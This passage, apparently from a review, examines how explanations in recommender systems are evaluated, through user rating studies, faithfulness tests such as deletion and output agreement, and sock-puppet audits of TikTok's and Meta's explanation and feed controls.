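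Many participants weren't interested enough to look at the explanation. When the researchers hid it behind a button, people clicked the button for 24% of the recommendations. When they showed only the first few words, people opened the rest for 14%. Some participants said later that they hadn't noticed the option, and others said they didn't need an explanation to decide.

### People can notice that a reason is missing

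Although participants tolerated a sentence like "this movie is a good match for you" as an explanation, Balog and Radlinski (2020), in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, found that people do draw some distinctions between explanations. The recommenders in their study were online workers, who read what a stranger liked and disliked, chose a film for them from a pool of 20, and wrote a short reason for the choice. The researchers gave each worker one of seven goals, such as persuading the reader or showing how they had made the decision. Other workers voted for the best explanations, and the strangers rated these on seven measures, each on a four-point scale.

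For comparison, the researchers also showed each person a film with a synopsis from a search engine, which is the same for everyone. These are some of the average ratings when people saw one film at a time:

| What the writer was trying to do | Persuasiveness | Trust | Effectiveness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the reader decide well | 3.27 | 3.25 | 3.12 | 3.37 |
| Show how they chose the film | 3.13 | 3.20 | 3.07 | 3.20 |
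| Persuade the reader | 2.86 | 2.94 | 2.68 | 2.83 |
| Build the reader's trust | 2.64 | 2.76 | 2.64 | 2.90 |
| None (synopsis) | 3.12 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 2.76 |

The synopsis was about as persuasive, trustworthy and useful as the best personal reason, but it scored lowest for transparency, significantly below the highest score. People noticed that a plot summary did not show what the recommendation was based on. The difference in transparency shrank and was no longer significant when they saw three films at once.

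It is much easier to notice that a reason is missing than that it is wrong. Balog and Radlinski regard the workers' explanations as genuine because the same person picked the film and explained the choice, but they had no independent record of how anyone had decided. Other workers voted one explanation the best for showing how its writer chose. It recommended *The Lion King* as a combination of romantic comedy, mystery, documentary, biography and several other things the reader liked. This gives a reason, but the film is not a documentary or a biography.

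The "conflicting goals" in the paper's subtitle appeared in an unexpected form. Explanations written to build trust scored significantly lower on trust than those written to help the reader decide. Explanations written to persuade also scored lower on persuasiveness, but that difference was not significant, and each average is based on only about 30 ratings. Scores on the different measures tended to be correlated, with transparency and scrutability the least correlated with the rest. This may be partly because people were rating the film as well as the explanation, since scores were much higher when they liked the film or wanted to see it. A company could therefore raise its explanation scores by recommending better films.

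### Understanding a reason that does not exist

Ahmad, Hellgren and Said (2025), in *Tell Me the Good Stuff*, asked 129 people to rate explanations for popular films. Some explanations included only good features, while others also included a drawback, such as the graphic violence in *Inglourious Basterds*. The researchers drafted the explanations with ChatGPT and edited them by hand. Their examples include a claim that the good features match films the participant has watched before, but the researchers had not used anyone's viewing history, and no recommender had chosen the films.

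Participants tended to agree with the statement "I understand why the item is recommended," even though the recommendations had no real reason behind them. The average rating was 3.80 out of 5 for explanations with only good features and 3.48 for those with a drawback. The instructions weaken this result somewhat, because they asked participants to judge the style and clarity of the explanations, not whether the films matched their own tastes. Some participants may have taken the statement to mean that the explanation was easy to follow.

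The one-sided explanations also scored higher for satisfaction, trust and effectiveness. A designer who relied on these ratings would remove the drawbacks and could report that transparency had improved, even though users would get less information. The lower transparency score for the two-sided version makes some sense, since a film's violence is not usually a reason to recommend it. The order of the text may also have affected the ratings, because the drawback always came last and several participants said that ending on a negative put them off. Ahmad and colleagues caution that people may want more balance when the stakes are higher than in choosing a film.

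A slant like this can also influence what people choose. *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (2023) deliberately slanted explanations toward the good or bad points of items whose relevance to users was already known. The slant had a stronger effect when the explanation was a list of features than when it was ordinary prose.

In the same study by Ahmad and colleagues, 78% of participants said it was important to understand why a service recommends a film. This can be reconciled with the engineering students' lack of interest in mechanisms if people want a reason that connects the film to them and assume that the system used that reason.

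### A true reason that did not seem transparent

*Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* tested a recommender that did use context. It selected past ratings from situations similar to the user's, based on mood, health, location and weather, and used those ratings to make recommendations. An explanation that cited the situation therefore named a factor that had influenced the result.

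The researchers compared the context explanation with five explanations that did not mention context and received 147 responses. The context explanation averaged 3.26 out of 5 for transparency, the same as a sentence that gave only the film's average rating. A sentence naming the director or actors scored highest, at 3.46. People took 8.25 seconds to rate a film from the context explanation and between 4.78 and 6.89 seconds from the others. Estimates made from the context explanation barely changed on average after people saw the film's details, but the explanations did not differ significantly on this measure.

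Explanations based on context may be better than these results indicate. The program generated the situations at random, so someone at work in the rain might have had to imagine being at home on a sunny day. The example sentence in the paper is also clumsy and lists the conditions without connecting them to the film. Opinions were divided, with 29% of the scores across the six measures the highest possible and 19% the lowest. The researchers suggest that people may have been more favourable when the random situation resembled their own.

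Still, the result gives designers reason to doubt that users will favor a faithful explanation. Users cannot know that the weather affected the ranking, and a director's name looks more like a reason to watch a film.

### Wanting to try something and liking it

Users can also misjudge whether an explanation has helped them choose. In *Do Social Explanations Work?*, Sharma and Cosley (2013) used information from Facebook to recommend unfamiliar musicians to 237 people. Participants saw each artist's name and picture beside one of five statements about who liked the artist, then rated how likely they were to check the artist out, from 0 to 10. At least three days later, 175 of them returned, listened to songs by some of the artists without seeing the statements again, and rated the music.

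| Statement | Likelihood of checking out | Rating after listening |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a random friend | 2.08 | 4.57 |
| Number of friends | 2.12 | 4.14 |
| Number of Facebook users | 2.36 | 4.86 |
| Name of a close friend | 2.52 | 4.57 |
| Name of a close friend and number of friends | 2.71 | 4.63 |

Close friends were the most persuasive, although the effect was small. After people listened to the music, the differences between the statements were no longer significant. The correlation between the two ratings was only 0.17, so the first accounted for about 3% of the variation in the second.

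Sharma and Cosley also tried to separate the influence of the statement from the participant's own inclinations. They treated the likelihood ratings as a mixture of two distributions:

h(x) = a · f(x) + (1 − a) · g(x)

Here f describes the ratings people would give anyway, which are mostly low, and g is a bell curve for the influence of the statement. The larger a is, the less the statement matters. The best-fitting value of a was 0.74 for the statement giving the number of friends and 0.61 for the one that also named a close friend. Even with the most persuasive statement, then, participants' own inclinations had more weight than the statement. These figures depend on the assumed shapes of the two curves, and the experiment had no condition without a statement to check them directly.

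The statements were true, since the friends had liked the artists. Some participants used them sensibly, giving more weight to friends whose taste they knew and rejecting artists liked by people with different tastes, but they still couldn't predict what they would enjoy. The sparse display was partly responsible, because listeners can learn very little about how a band sounds from a name and a photograph. But the result shows why we can't conclude from Feng and colleagues' finding about the intention to watch whether viewers chose better films.

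### What the ratings leave open

A service could replace the knowledge-graph recommender with one that ranks films by how much money each viewing earns, and still show *Dark Water* with the words "because you watched *Interstellar*, another drama". The explanation would no longer be true, but viewers would see the same screen and have no reason to rate it differently, so researchers could not detect the change with a questionnaire, however many people filled it in.

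Ratings can still establish that people find an explanation clear, accept it, and feel they understand the recommendation. If people also try the item, as Sharma and Cosley's listeners did, the experiment can show whether the explanation helped them judge the item. A company that wants to help customers choose has good reason to collect this evidence.

It is less certain how far the results apply to other people. In *Whom do Explanations Serve?*, Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2025) reviewed 124 papers containing 158 user studies of recommendation explanations and found that the participants often did not represent the people who use such systems. Researchers had also measured the effects too differently for the reviewers to combine the results in a meta-analysis.

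Acceptance is also hard to interpret because participants in these experiments generally took the explanations at face value. Shmaryahu and colleagues could have told the students that the complex model had not supplied any of the reasons, then asked again whether they wanted such explanations on Netflix. Some would probably have said yes, since a shared director is useful to know about anyway. Others might have asked for the real reason, which the researchers could have given only by examining the model.

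## Tests of explanations against the model

Researchers can test a stated reason against the recommending model without asking anyone whether it sounds convincing. They have mainly checked whether an explaining model makes the same recommendations as the recommending model (output agreement), whether the recommendation changes when they remove the inputs an explanation cites (deletion), and whether the explanation stays the same when they generate it again (stability).

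### Output agreement

Many explanations come from a second, simpler model that could make recommendations itself. Output agreement is the share of the recommending model's choices that the explaining model also makes:

agreement = (1 / |U|) · Σ |R(u) ∩ E(u)| / n

Here U is the set of users, R(u) is the recommending model's top n items for user u, and E(u) is the explaining model's top n. If n is 20 and 15 products appear on both lists, agreement for that user is 0.75. Shmaryahu and colleagues reported "fidelity", a looser measure of the same kind, for their simple recommenders.

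Two models can agree completely for different reasons. In the earlier film example, collaborative filtering put F first because of the user's rating of C. Suppose the explaining model scores every quirky film at the user's average centred rating of quirky films, and every other film at 0. The user's centred ratings of A and B average 1.25, so F scores 1.25 and G scores 0. Both models recommend F, so their agreement is 1. But if the user had never rated C, collaborative filtering would have recommended G, while the explaining model would still have recommended F.

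Testing more users reveals such differences only where the two reasons lead to different films. If collaborative filtering also recommends mostly quirky films to people who like them, the two models could recommend the same films to thousands of users.

### Comparing the reasons themselves

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Reusable Model-agnostic Framework for Faithfully Explainable Recommendation and System Scrutability*, compared reasons directly by choosing recommending models whose own reasons are on record. Some of these models calculate with named aspects of products, such as price or sound, which a program extracted from customer reviews. The procedure for them is:

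1. Train the recommending model and record the five aspects that counted most for each of its top 20 products.
2. Give a separate explaining model the recommending model's scores, but not its structure or its recorded reasons.
3. Train the explaining model to reproduce those scores, a technique called knowledge distillation.
4. Take the explaining model's own five most important aspects for each product.
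5. Count how many aspects the two lists share.

The explaining models score a product by adding up, over aspects a, how well each one matches the user u and the product i:

score(u, i) = Σ s(u, a) · s(i, a)

A "hard" version uses only aspects that appear in both the user's and the product's reviews, while a "soft" version uses every aspect. For comparison, Xu and colleagues also trained both versions on the customers' recorded interactions with products, without any information from the recommending model.

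They used three categories of Amazon products. The largest, electronics, had 3,151 customers, 3,253 products and 200 aspects. These are the results there for A2CF, a recommending model based on neural networks:

| Explaining model | Trained on | Products in common, out of 20 | Share of aspects in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Customers' interactions | 4.85 | 0.064 |
| Soft | Recommending model's scores | 14.52 | 0.153 |
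| Hard | Customers' interactions | 2.15 | 0.147 |
| Hard | Recommending model's scores | 2.36 | 0.369 |
| Random | None | 0.16 | 0.026 |

(The published formula for the last column counts shared aspects without dividing by five. But the random score is close to 5/200, so the figures appear to be shares.)

The soft model trained on scores matched nearly three-quarters of the original model's recommendations but about 15% of its reasons. The hard model matched few of the recommendations but more than twice as many of the reasons, so a company that chose its explaining model by output agreement would have chosen the less faithful one.

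The table also shows roughly how much decoupling reduces the match between the explanations and the recommending model's reasons. An explaining model trained only on customers' interactions is decoupled, although it learns from the same kind of data as the recommending model. Trained this way, the hard version found about 0.7 of the five recorded aspects per product, against 1.8 when it learned from the recommending model's scores. Even then, most of the reasons didn't match. In the other two categories, the best explaining model shared 0.244 and 0.216 of A2CF's aspects.

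Xu and colleagues also tested recommenders that follow paths through a knowledge graph, including one for music from Last.fm. They scored the similarity of two paths by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, with 1 meaning identical. On electronics, their method scored 0.469 for one such recommender, a small improvement over the 0.416 for random paths.

This procedure needs a reliable record of how the model produced each recommendation, and even these models provide only a partial one. EFM, a second aspect-based recommender in the study, combines its aspect score with a separate predicted rating, so its top five aspects leave out part of the calculation. Matrix factorisation has no named aspects to record, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established way to measure faithfulness for such models by this kind of comparison.

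### Deleting the cited inputs

A deletion test doesn't need a record of reasons. If an explanation cites a set S of items from a user's history H, the engineer removes S and checks whether the recommended item i falls out of the top K:

deletion success = (1 / |U|) · Σ [rank of i given H without S > K]

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues define the probability of necessity for cited features, and the formula applies it to items from the user's history.

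Xu and colleagues deleted aspects instead of past items. They took products near the top of a customer's list that the customer had not chosen, set the explaining model's most important aspect to zero in the recommending model, and measured how far each product fell. With A2CF on electronics, products fell 1,411 places on average when the aspect came from the hard model trained on scores, and 458 when it came from the hard model trained on interactions. Individual results varied widely. Zeroing "sound" moved a video camera from 1st to 1,332nd for one customer, while zeroing "feature" moved it only to 2nd for another.

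These averages are hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't include the effect of masking a random aspect. *EviSnap* (2026), which recommends films based on people's music reviews and music based on their film reviews, does include such a control. Deleting the concepts it cites changes its predictions far more than deleting random ones. But its score is a sum of concept terms, so removing the largest terms was always likely to have the largest effect.

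Another control is to delete items in the opposite order. In *From Top-1 to Top-K*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared eleven explanation methods on six recommendation models. In one test they removed a tenth of the user's history at a time, starting with the items an explanation method ranked as most important, and recorded how often the recommended item was still in the top three. They then repeated the test starting with the least important items. When LIME-RS, a method described below, was used to explain matrix factorisation on MovieLens, the film stayed in the top three at 15% of the steps in the first order and 60% in the second, so the ranking clearly contained information about the model. On Amazon fashion products, the figures were 14.7% and 15.0%. Customers there had only five or six recorded purchases each, and almost any deletion pushed the product out of the top three.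 Without the second test, the 14.7% would have made LIME-RS look very faithful.

Removing a user's history a tenth at a time also tests longer explanations than users see, because an explanation on a screen cites two or three films rather than half a history. Baklanov, Bogina and colleagues (2025) object in *Refining Fidelity Metrics for Explainable Recommendations* that such tests average over whole histories, remove different numbers of items for different users, and mix items that support the recommendation with items that count against it. They propose deleting a fixed number of supporting items.

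*Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* used this stricter test to compare its own method, SPINRec, with nine alternatives. SPINRec did best on MovieLens with matrix factorisation, but deleting the three films it ranked highest still left the recommended film in the top five for 94% of users. The film also kept about 96% of its original score from the model. With a neural network recommender, the film stayed in the top five for 75% of users.

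A short explanation can name the most influential films and still account for little of the recommendation. When a user's history contains dozens of films, the recommendation may depend slightly on many of them rather than mainly on three. "Because you watched these three films" would then be true but incomplete, and a user who deleted those films to get rid of the recommendation would usually still see it.

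### The smallest set of actions

An engineer can also search for an explanation that is guaranteed to pass the test, rather than write one and test it afterwards. *PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) defines an explanation as the smallest set of a user's own actions, such as purchases or ratings, whose removal would change the top recommendation. Checking every subset is impractical, since 100 actions have about 10³⁰ subsets. PRINCE avoids checking them all by using a property of Personalized PageRank, the recommender it explains.

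That recommender imagines someone walking at random along the links of a graph and regularly jumping back to the user. The items the walker reaches most often get the highest scores. Any walk from the user to an item must leave through one of the user's actions. The lead of the recommended item over a rival is therefore positive exactly when this sum is positive:

Σ W(a) · (P(a, recommended) − P(a, rival))

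The sum runs over the actions a that remain. W(a) is the weight of the link for that action, and P(a, x) is the score of item x for a walk starting at the other end of the link, with all the user's own links removed. Because those links are already gone from the calculation of P, removing an action takes its term out of the sum and leaves the other terms unchanged. (The remaining links do gain weight, but all by the same factor, which can't change the sign.)

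PRINCE sorts the terms and removes the largest until the sum turns negative. If removing the three largest terms isn't enough, removing any other three can't be enough either, so the resulting set is the smallest for that rival. PRINCE repeats this for each rival and keeps the smallest of these sets.

In Ghazimatin and colleagues' toy example, a user has two actions, with terms of 0.095 and −0.022. The sum is positive (0.073), so the recommended item scores higher than its rival, 0.160 to 0.085. Removing the first action leaves −0.022, and the rival scores higher, 0.110 to 0.078.

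Comparing items in this way can produce a more sensible reason than looking at one item's score. PRINCE explained a recommendation for a baby stroller with one action, a high rating for a storage unit in the baby category. A simpler method, which removed the actions that contributed most to the stroller's own score, needed five actions, starting with one involving men's hair paste. With five candidates for first place, PRINCE's explanations averaged 3.41 actions on Amazon data, compared with 4.62 for the simpler method.

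The guarantee applies only to a given set of candidate items. As the number of candidates rose from 3 to 20, the average explanation shrank from 5.09 actions to 1.80, because it became easier to find one that could overtake the recommended item. Several sets of actions can also tie for smallest, so the set PRINCE finds may not be the only one whose removal would change the recommendation.

The guarantee also depends on the type of recommender. In a neural network, the effect of one action can depend on which others are present, so the terms are no longer fixed. When Nguyen and colleagues applied PRINCE to matrix factorisation, deleting the actions it cited pushed the item out of the top three in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 71% to 81% for LXR, a method that learns which inputs matter. The comparison is a little unfair to PRINCE, which aims only to displace the item from first place.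 But on the Amazon data it cited fewer than one action on average, which suggests it often found nothing to remove.

### Running the explanation again

LIME-RS, the recommender version of LIME, works with any recommending model because it only needs the model's scores. Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2021), in *Adherence and Constancy in LIME-RS Explanations for Recommendation*, describe how it explains a film:

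1. It draws a random sample of other films, with popular films more likely to appear.
2. It gets the recommending model's score for each one for the same user.
3. It fits a linear model that predicts these scores from the films' genres, giving more weight to films similar to the recommended one.
4. It presents the genres with the largest weights as the reasons.

The fitting step minimises

Σ π(x) · (f(x) − e(x))²

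where f(x) is the recommending model's score for film x, e(x) is the linear model's estimate, and π(x) is larger for films closer to the recommended one. LIME-RS samples real films because changing genres artificially could produce nonsense, such as *The Matrix* as a western.

The sample differs each time, so the reasons can too. Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2022), in *An analysis of local explanation with LIME-RS*, generated ten explanations of each user's top recommendation and measured stability, which they call constancy:

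stability at position k = (1 / |U|) · Σ (count of the most common genre at position k) / 10

If "science fiction" comes first in seven of the ten explanations for a user, that user contributes 0.7. Anelli and colleagues also checked how often the top genre was not one of the film's genres. Both recommenders in the study use genres. One finds similar films, and the other matches a profile of the user to the film.

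| Recommender | Data | Stability, 1st genre | Stability, 3rd genre | 1st genre not the film's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar films | MovieLens 1M | 0.91 | 0.69 | 28% |
| Similar films | MovieLens Small | 0.88 | 0.66 | 24% |
| Similar films | Yahoo! Movies | 0.92 | 0.72 | 36% |
| User profile | MovieLens 1M | 0.89 | 0.77 | 54% |
| User profile | MovieLens Small | 0.95 | 0.83 | 44% |
| User profile | Yahoo! Movies | 0.97 | 0.89 | 10% |

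The fourth row shows that a stable explanation can still be wrong. The first genre was usually the same from run to run, but more than half the time it didn't belong to the film. A program that gave "because you like comedies" as the reason for every recommendation would be perfectly stable. Instability is more informative, because the model and the recommendation don't change between runs, so two different genres can't both be the main reason. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore et al., 2021) includes the same kind of repetition in a set of tests for LIME and SHAP generally.

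The wrong genres may partly come from misreading the linear model. A large weight for "war" means that nearby war films tend to score higher with this user. The weight adds nothing to the estimate for a film that isn't a war film, so a program could drop every genre the film lacks. The explanations would then describe the film accurately, but this wouldn't show that the remaining genres influenced its score. Both recommenders did worse than a list of the most popular films, so the figures may not hold for better recommenders.

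### Where deletion tests mislead

Deleting inputs can create a user history unlike any in the model's training data. In SPINRec's tests, an autoencoder given only the two most important films from a user's history scored the recommended film, on average, 3.6 times as high as it did with the full history. Such a score is hard to interpret as a share of the original. SPINRec starts from another real user's history instead of an empty one, gradually changes it into this user's, and records how each film affects the score along the way. The intermediate histories still contain fractions of films, unlike any real history. SPINRec also tries several starting points and keeps the explanation that does best on a chosen test of faithfulness, so any faults in that test can affect the choice.

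Inputs can also substitute for one another, like the two car packages that each made parking easy. Deleting one at a time would then make it seem that neither mattered. Xu and colleagues found this problem on Last.fm, where hundreds of similar paths could connect a listener to the same recommendation, so removing one path left the item in first place.

The opposite error matters more for explanations built from tags. Suppose people had tagged C "quirky" as well. An engineer could test "because you like quirky films" by deleting the user's ratings of all quirky films, and F would lose its place. The explanation would pass, although the model doesn't use tags. A better test is to remove the tag from every film and keep the ratings. The recommendation wouldn't change, which shows that only the ratings mattered.

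Most of these tests edit the user's history without changing the trained model. Nguyen and colleagues keep its parameters fixed because they want to explain the model that made the recommendation. Retraining without the deleted data would instead show what the company would have recommended if it had never had that data. In the film example, deleting the user's rating of C changes one input, but retraining would also recalculate the similarity between C and F without this user.

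Retraining adds noise as well, since two training runs can differ even on the same data. *Spectral Biclustering-Driven Scalability for Post-Hoc Explainability in Recommender Systems* (2026) removes whole blocks of interactions and retrains the model. Repeatedly removing random blocks had an effect on ranking quality that was close to zero on average, but individual runs varied noticeably. The paper also checks whether the results are distorted by starting from the old model's parameters, which saves time but might preserve traces of the deleted data. For the blocks examined, the direction of the effect on one accuracy measure stayed the same.

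Finally, a deletion test run on the model alone misses filters applied later. In the earlier case, film H outscored F but had lost its licence, so the test would start with H, the wrong film, in first place. The engineer would have to run the test through the whole service. Restoring H's licence there would remove F from the top without any change to the user's ratings.

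## Audits of explanations on deployed platforms

Outsiders can study TikTok or Facebook by opening accounts and deciding exactly what those accounts do, though they can't delete a rating and rerun the recommender as an engineer inside the company can. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022) lists using such accounts as one of five ways to audit an online system, along with methods such as reading its code or scraping its pages.

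Researchers call these automated accounts sock puppets. A program scrolls, watches, likes or follows according to a script, which gives the researchers a complete record of the account's behaviour. If the platform explains a recommendation by citing something the user did, the researchers can check the record. Ordinary users would have to rely on memory, and few could list every video they have commented on.

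### An account that had never commented

TikTok began rolling out explanations on 20 December 2022. Dazed describes the feature as a question mark icon on the For You page, the stream of videos that TikTok picks for each user. The company wrote in its announcement, quoted in Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*, that the tool would help people understand why it had recommended a particular video.

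A journalist at dot.LA tried TikTok's explanations of its recommendations for a week and a half and found that not every video had one. For a Christmas sangria recipe, TikTok's reasons were that the journalist had shared similar videos and that the video was popular in the country. The journalist did send recipes to friends, so the first reason was true, but the journalist could not tell from the screen whether it had affected the ranking.

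Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, tested the feature more systematically. They used sock puppet accounts to collect a large set of videos with TikTok's explanations. Some accounts liked, shared or followed, while others did not engage with the videos. The researchers then compared the reasons TikTok gave with information about the videos and with what the accounts had done.

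In an audit of its explanations, TikTok always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", which applies equally to everyone in the country. Many of the other reasons did not fit the accounts' behaviour. One account had never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos recommended to it.

### What the false reason proves

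The statement about the user's comments was false. It was almost certainly unfaithful to the model too, because comments that don't exist can't raise a video's ranking. The only exception would be if TikTok had wrongly credited the account with someone else's comments. The recommending model might then have used them, which would make the explanation faithful to the model.

The audit can't show which signals the model did use or where the sentence came from. The explanation software might have picked the sentence from a fixed list, or it might have taken the model's prediction of how likely a user is to comment on a video and turned it into a statement about the past. An outsider would see the same words in either case.

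The finding about comments is unusually clear because it holds under any definition of "similar". To check a claim about liking similar videos, an auditor has to decide which videos count as similar, and that choice can change the result. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) used two measures based on hashtags. Suppose two videos have ten different hashtags between them and share two. The stricter measure, Jaccard similarity, gives 2/10, or 20%. The more lenient one gives 100% to any pair with at least one match. An auditor using the lenient measure would accept many explanations that an auditor using the stricter one would reject, but both would reject an explanation that cites comments if the account has made none.

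Some other results of this kind are less certain. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) cite Mousavi and colleagues for a method in which auditors identify a video by pressing "Share" and copying its address. TikTok might treat this as a sign of interest, so an account meant to be passive could appear to have shared videos, though not to have commented on them.

### How quickly findings date

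In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier experiments on what influences TikTok's recommendations, including Boeker and Urman's from more than three and a half years before. They ran new accounts in pairs, with one as a control and the other doing something extra, such as following five creators in each session. Each account was meant to go through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart.

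The earlier research had found that following a creator influenced the feed most. In 2025, watching videos for longer had the strongest effect, and following came second. Feeds had also become more varied. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were about 10% similar on average, compared with 35% in Boeker and Urman's study.

Part of this change may be due to the method. After the experiment, Mosnar and colleagues used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The watch histories were almost exactly right, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. Ordinary accounts used only through the website were missing the same records, while actions taken in the phone app appeared as expected. Following may therefore have seemed to have little effect because TikTok never registered it.

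Missing records can also mislead audits of explanations. If TikTok failed to mention a creator whom an account had followed on the website, a researcher might blame the explanation software when the company had no record of the follow. Requesting the records could also help to settle whether TikTok had wrongly attributed comments to the account that had posted none.

The work took roughly nine person-months. TikTok changed the structure of its web pages several times during the study, so the researchers had to keep modifying their program. TikTok banned five of the accounts towards the end of the study and another 15 afterwards. It banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the audit there.

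Mosnar and colleagues borrowed a similarity measure from the explanation audit but did not retest the explanations. The 34% figure therefore applies to TikTok's software as it was when Mousavi and colleagues collected their data. The company may have changed the explanations, the ranking or both since then.

### Auditors who bought the advertisements

An earlier audit of Facebook had an advantage that the TikTok audits lacked, because the researchers knew part of the real reason. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, placed advertisements themselves and compared Facebook's explanations with the audience they had asked for:

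1. They recruited 35 people to install a browser extension that recorded the advertisements they saw and Facebook's answer to "Why am I seeing this?"
2. They created advertisements for holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice, and aimed them at attributes that Facebook had assigned to these people, such as an interest in video games.
3. They narrowed the audience and usually bid about €25 per 1,000 views, roughly three times what Facebook suggested, so that the advertisements would reach the people with the extension.
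4. They checked which of the chosen attributes appeared in the explanations.

Of 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one of these people, producing 254 explanations. That is a small sample for estimating how often explanations go wrong across Facebook, but one counterexample is enough to show that they are not always complete.

The researchers ran 79 campaigns, each aimed at people who had two or three specified attributes. Facebook's explanations never showed more than one of them. When the attributes were of the same type, Facebook appeared to choose the most common, as it did in all 52 explanations from 23 campaigns designed to test this. For example, the explanation for an advertisement aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) cited video games.

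The most common attribute is usually the least informative, because it excludes the fewest people. If an advertiser wanted to reach people interested in both video games and a rare illness, Facebook would probably have cited video games. Andreou and colleagues point out that an advertiser could deliberately hide a sensitive attribute by adding one that almost everyone has, such as using Facebook on a mobile device.

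The researchers also distinguish incorrect explanations from misleading ones. An explanation is incorrect if it states that the advertiser used an attribute it didn't use, and misleading if it only suggests that the advertiser may have used it. In 65 campaigns, the researchers chose no location, yet every explanation added that there "may be other reasons", including that the advertiser wanted to reach people in the place where the user was. The researchers suspect that Facebook filled in the user's location automatically and don't think it intended to mislead anyone.

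Even a complete list of the advertiser's choices would have explained only part of why a user saw an advertisement. The advertiser defines an audience, but Facebook then runs an auction to decide which advertisement each member sees. The auction depends on rival bids and Facebook's own matching algorithm. Andreou and colleagues left the auction for future work, so their audit tested whether Facebook accurately reported the advertiser's instructions, not whether it explained its own selection.

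### What Meta has changed since

Facebook extended explanations to ordinary posts in 2019 with a feature called "Why am I seeing this post?" According to the company's *More Clarity, More Control* (2019), this was the first time it had built information about ranking into the app.

In 2023 Meta added a section called "Your activity" to its explanations of advertisements. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, report that it lists past activity that influenced the delivery of the advertisement, and that the list comes from machine-learning models similar to those that inform delivery. This should bring the listed reasons closer to the ones behind Meta's selection. But similar models can still rely on different reasons, as the earlier comparisons of explaining and recommending models showed.

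Meta now does more of the ad targeting itself. Advertisers who use its Advantage+ audience tool no longer have to specify interests, because Meta's software looks for suitable people using past purchases, browsing and the behaviour of similar users. An explanation that lists the advertiser's criteria then contains very little information.

In early 2024 Castleman and Korolova collected 3,868 advertisements from 201 people. Of the local advertisements, such as those for property or events in a particular town, 67% had explanations that listed only generic criteria, such as being over 18 and living in the United States. Castleman and Korolova call these explanations unfaithful. The explanations may have listed the advertiser's choices correctly and left out Meta's, but the researchers couldn't tell which advertisements had used Advantage+, Meta's automated targeting.

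The same study tested a control that is supposed to reduce advertisements on a chosen topic. The researchers asked a random half of the participants to select "See less" for either parenting or body weight control. The table gives the average share of advertisements related to the topic, with partly related ones counting as half:

| Topic | Group | Before | A week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting | "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
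| Parenting | No action | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Body weight control | "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Body weight control | No action | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control is ineffective, because differences between the groups were not statistically significant. But for both topics, the people who used it fared better than those who didn't. Only 46 people used it for parenting and 28 for body weight, and each shared seven or eight advertisements per round, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers had also asked participants who saw no related advertisements to visit websites about their topic, which gave Meta fresh evidence of interest.

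### Topic lists that users can edit

More recently, Meta has begun showing people a list of the interests it has inferred and letting them change it. It introduced a tool called "Your Algorithm" for Instagram's short videos in December 2025, and Facebook now has one with the same name. Bell (2026), in *Don't like your Facebook feed?*, reported in October that Meta wanted Facebook users to describe what they would like to see instead.

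The Facebook version of Your Algorithm generates a list of topics from a person's actions in the app, as described in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). The person can remove topics, add others, or ask a chatbot in ordinary language for more of something. According to Meta's November 2026 explainer, a newly added topic gets extra weight for a limited period.

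This is a claim about ranking, which makes it more useful than a sentence like "You commented on similar videos", but it covers only the topics that people add. The topics already on the list might be inputs to the ranking, or the system might rank posts directly from viewing behaviour and produce the list separately as a summary. A keen baker would either way find "sourdough" on the list and bread videos in the feed.

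If the baker removes "sourdough" and the bread videos disappear, that would be good evidence that the control works. It wouldn't show that the topic had helped to select the earlier videos, because Meta could apply the removal as a separate filter. To test whether the topic affects selection, an engineer at Meta could delete "sourdough" from the stored list without registering the deletion as a user request, keep the viewing history unchanged, and see whether the ranking changed.

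Outsiders have no access to the stored list, but they can test whether editing it affects the feed, provided they know what the feed would have looked like without the edit.

### Copying an account to change one signal

To make this comparison on TikTok, Kaplan and colleagues recorded the data that the app sends when an account watches or skips videos, then sent the same data from new accounts. TikTok treated the new accounts as if they had watched the same videos. In a check with cooking videos, four copied accounts received about as many of these videos as the original account, and considerably more than accounts with no history.

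The researchers could then give identical accounts different instructions. They made six copies of an account that had watched cooking videos, assigned two copies to each of three behaviours, and recorded the next 200 videos each copy received.

| What the copies did with cooking videos | Share of cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

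To judge whether a difference like this could be chance, the researchers used a standard test for two proportions:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, p is their average, and n is the number of videos for each behaviour (400). Comparing watching with skipping gives z = 0.145 / 0.030, or about 4.9, well above the 2.58 needed at the 99% confidence level. The test assumes that the 400 videos are independent, which is doubtful because an account's reaction to one video can influence the next. The researchers later got better evidence by repeating the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not Interested" reduced the unwanted videos significantly more than skipping did in 10 of those 15 runs.

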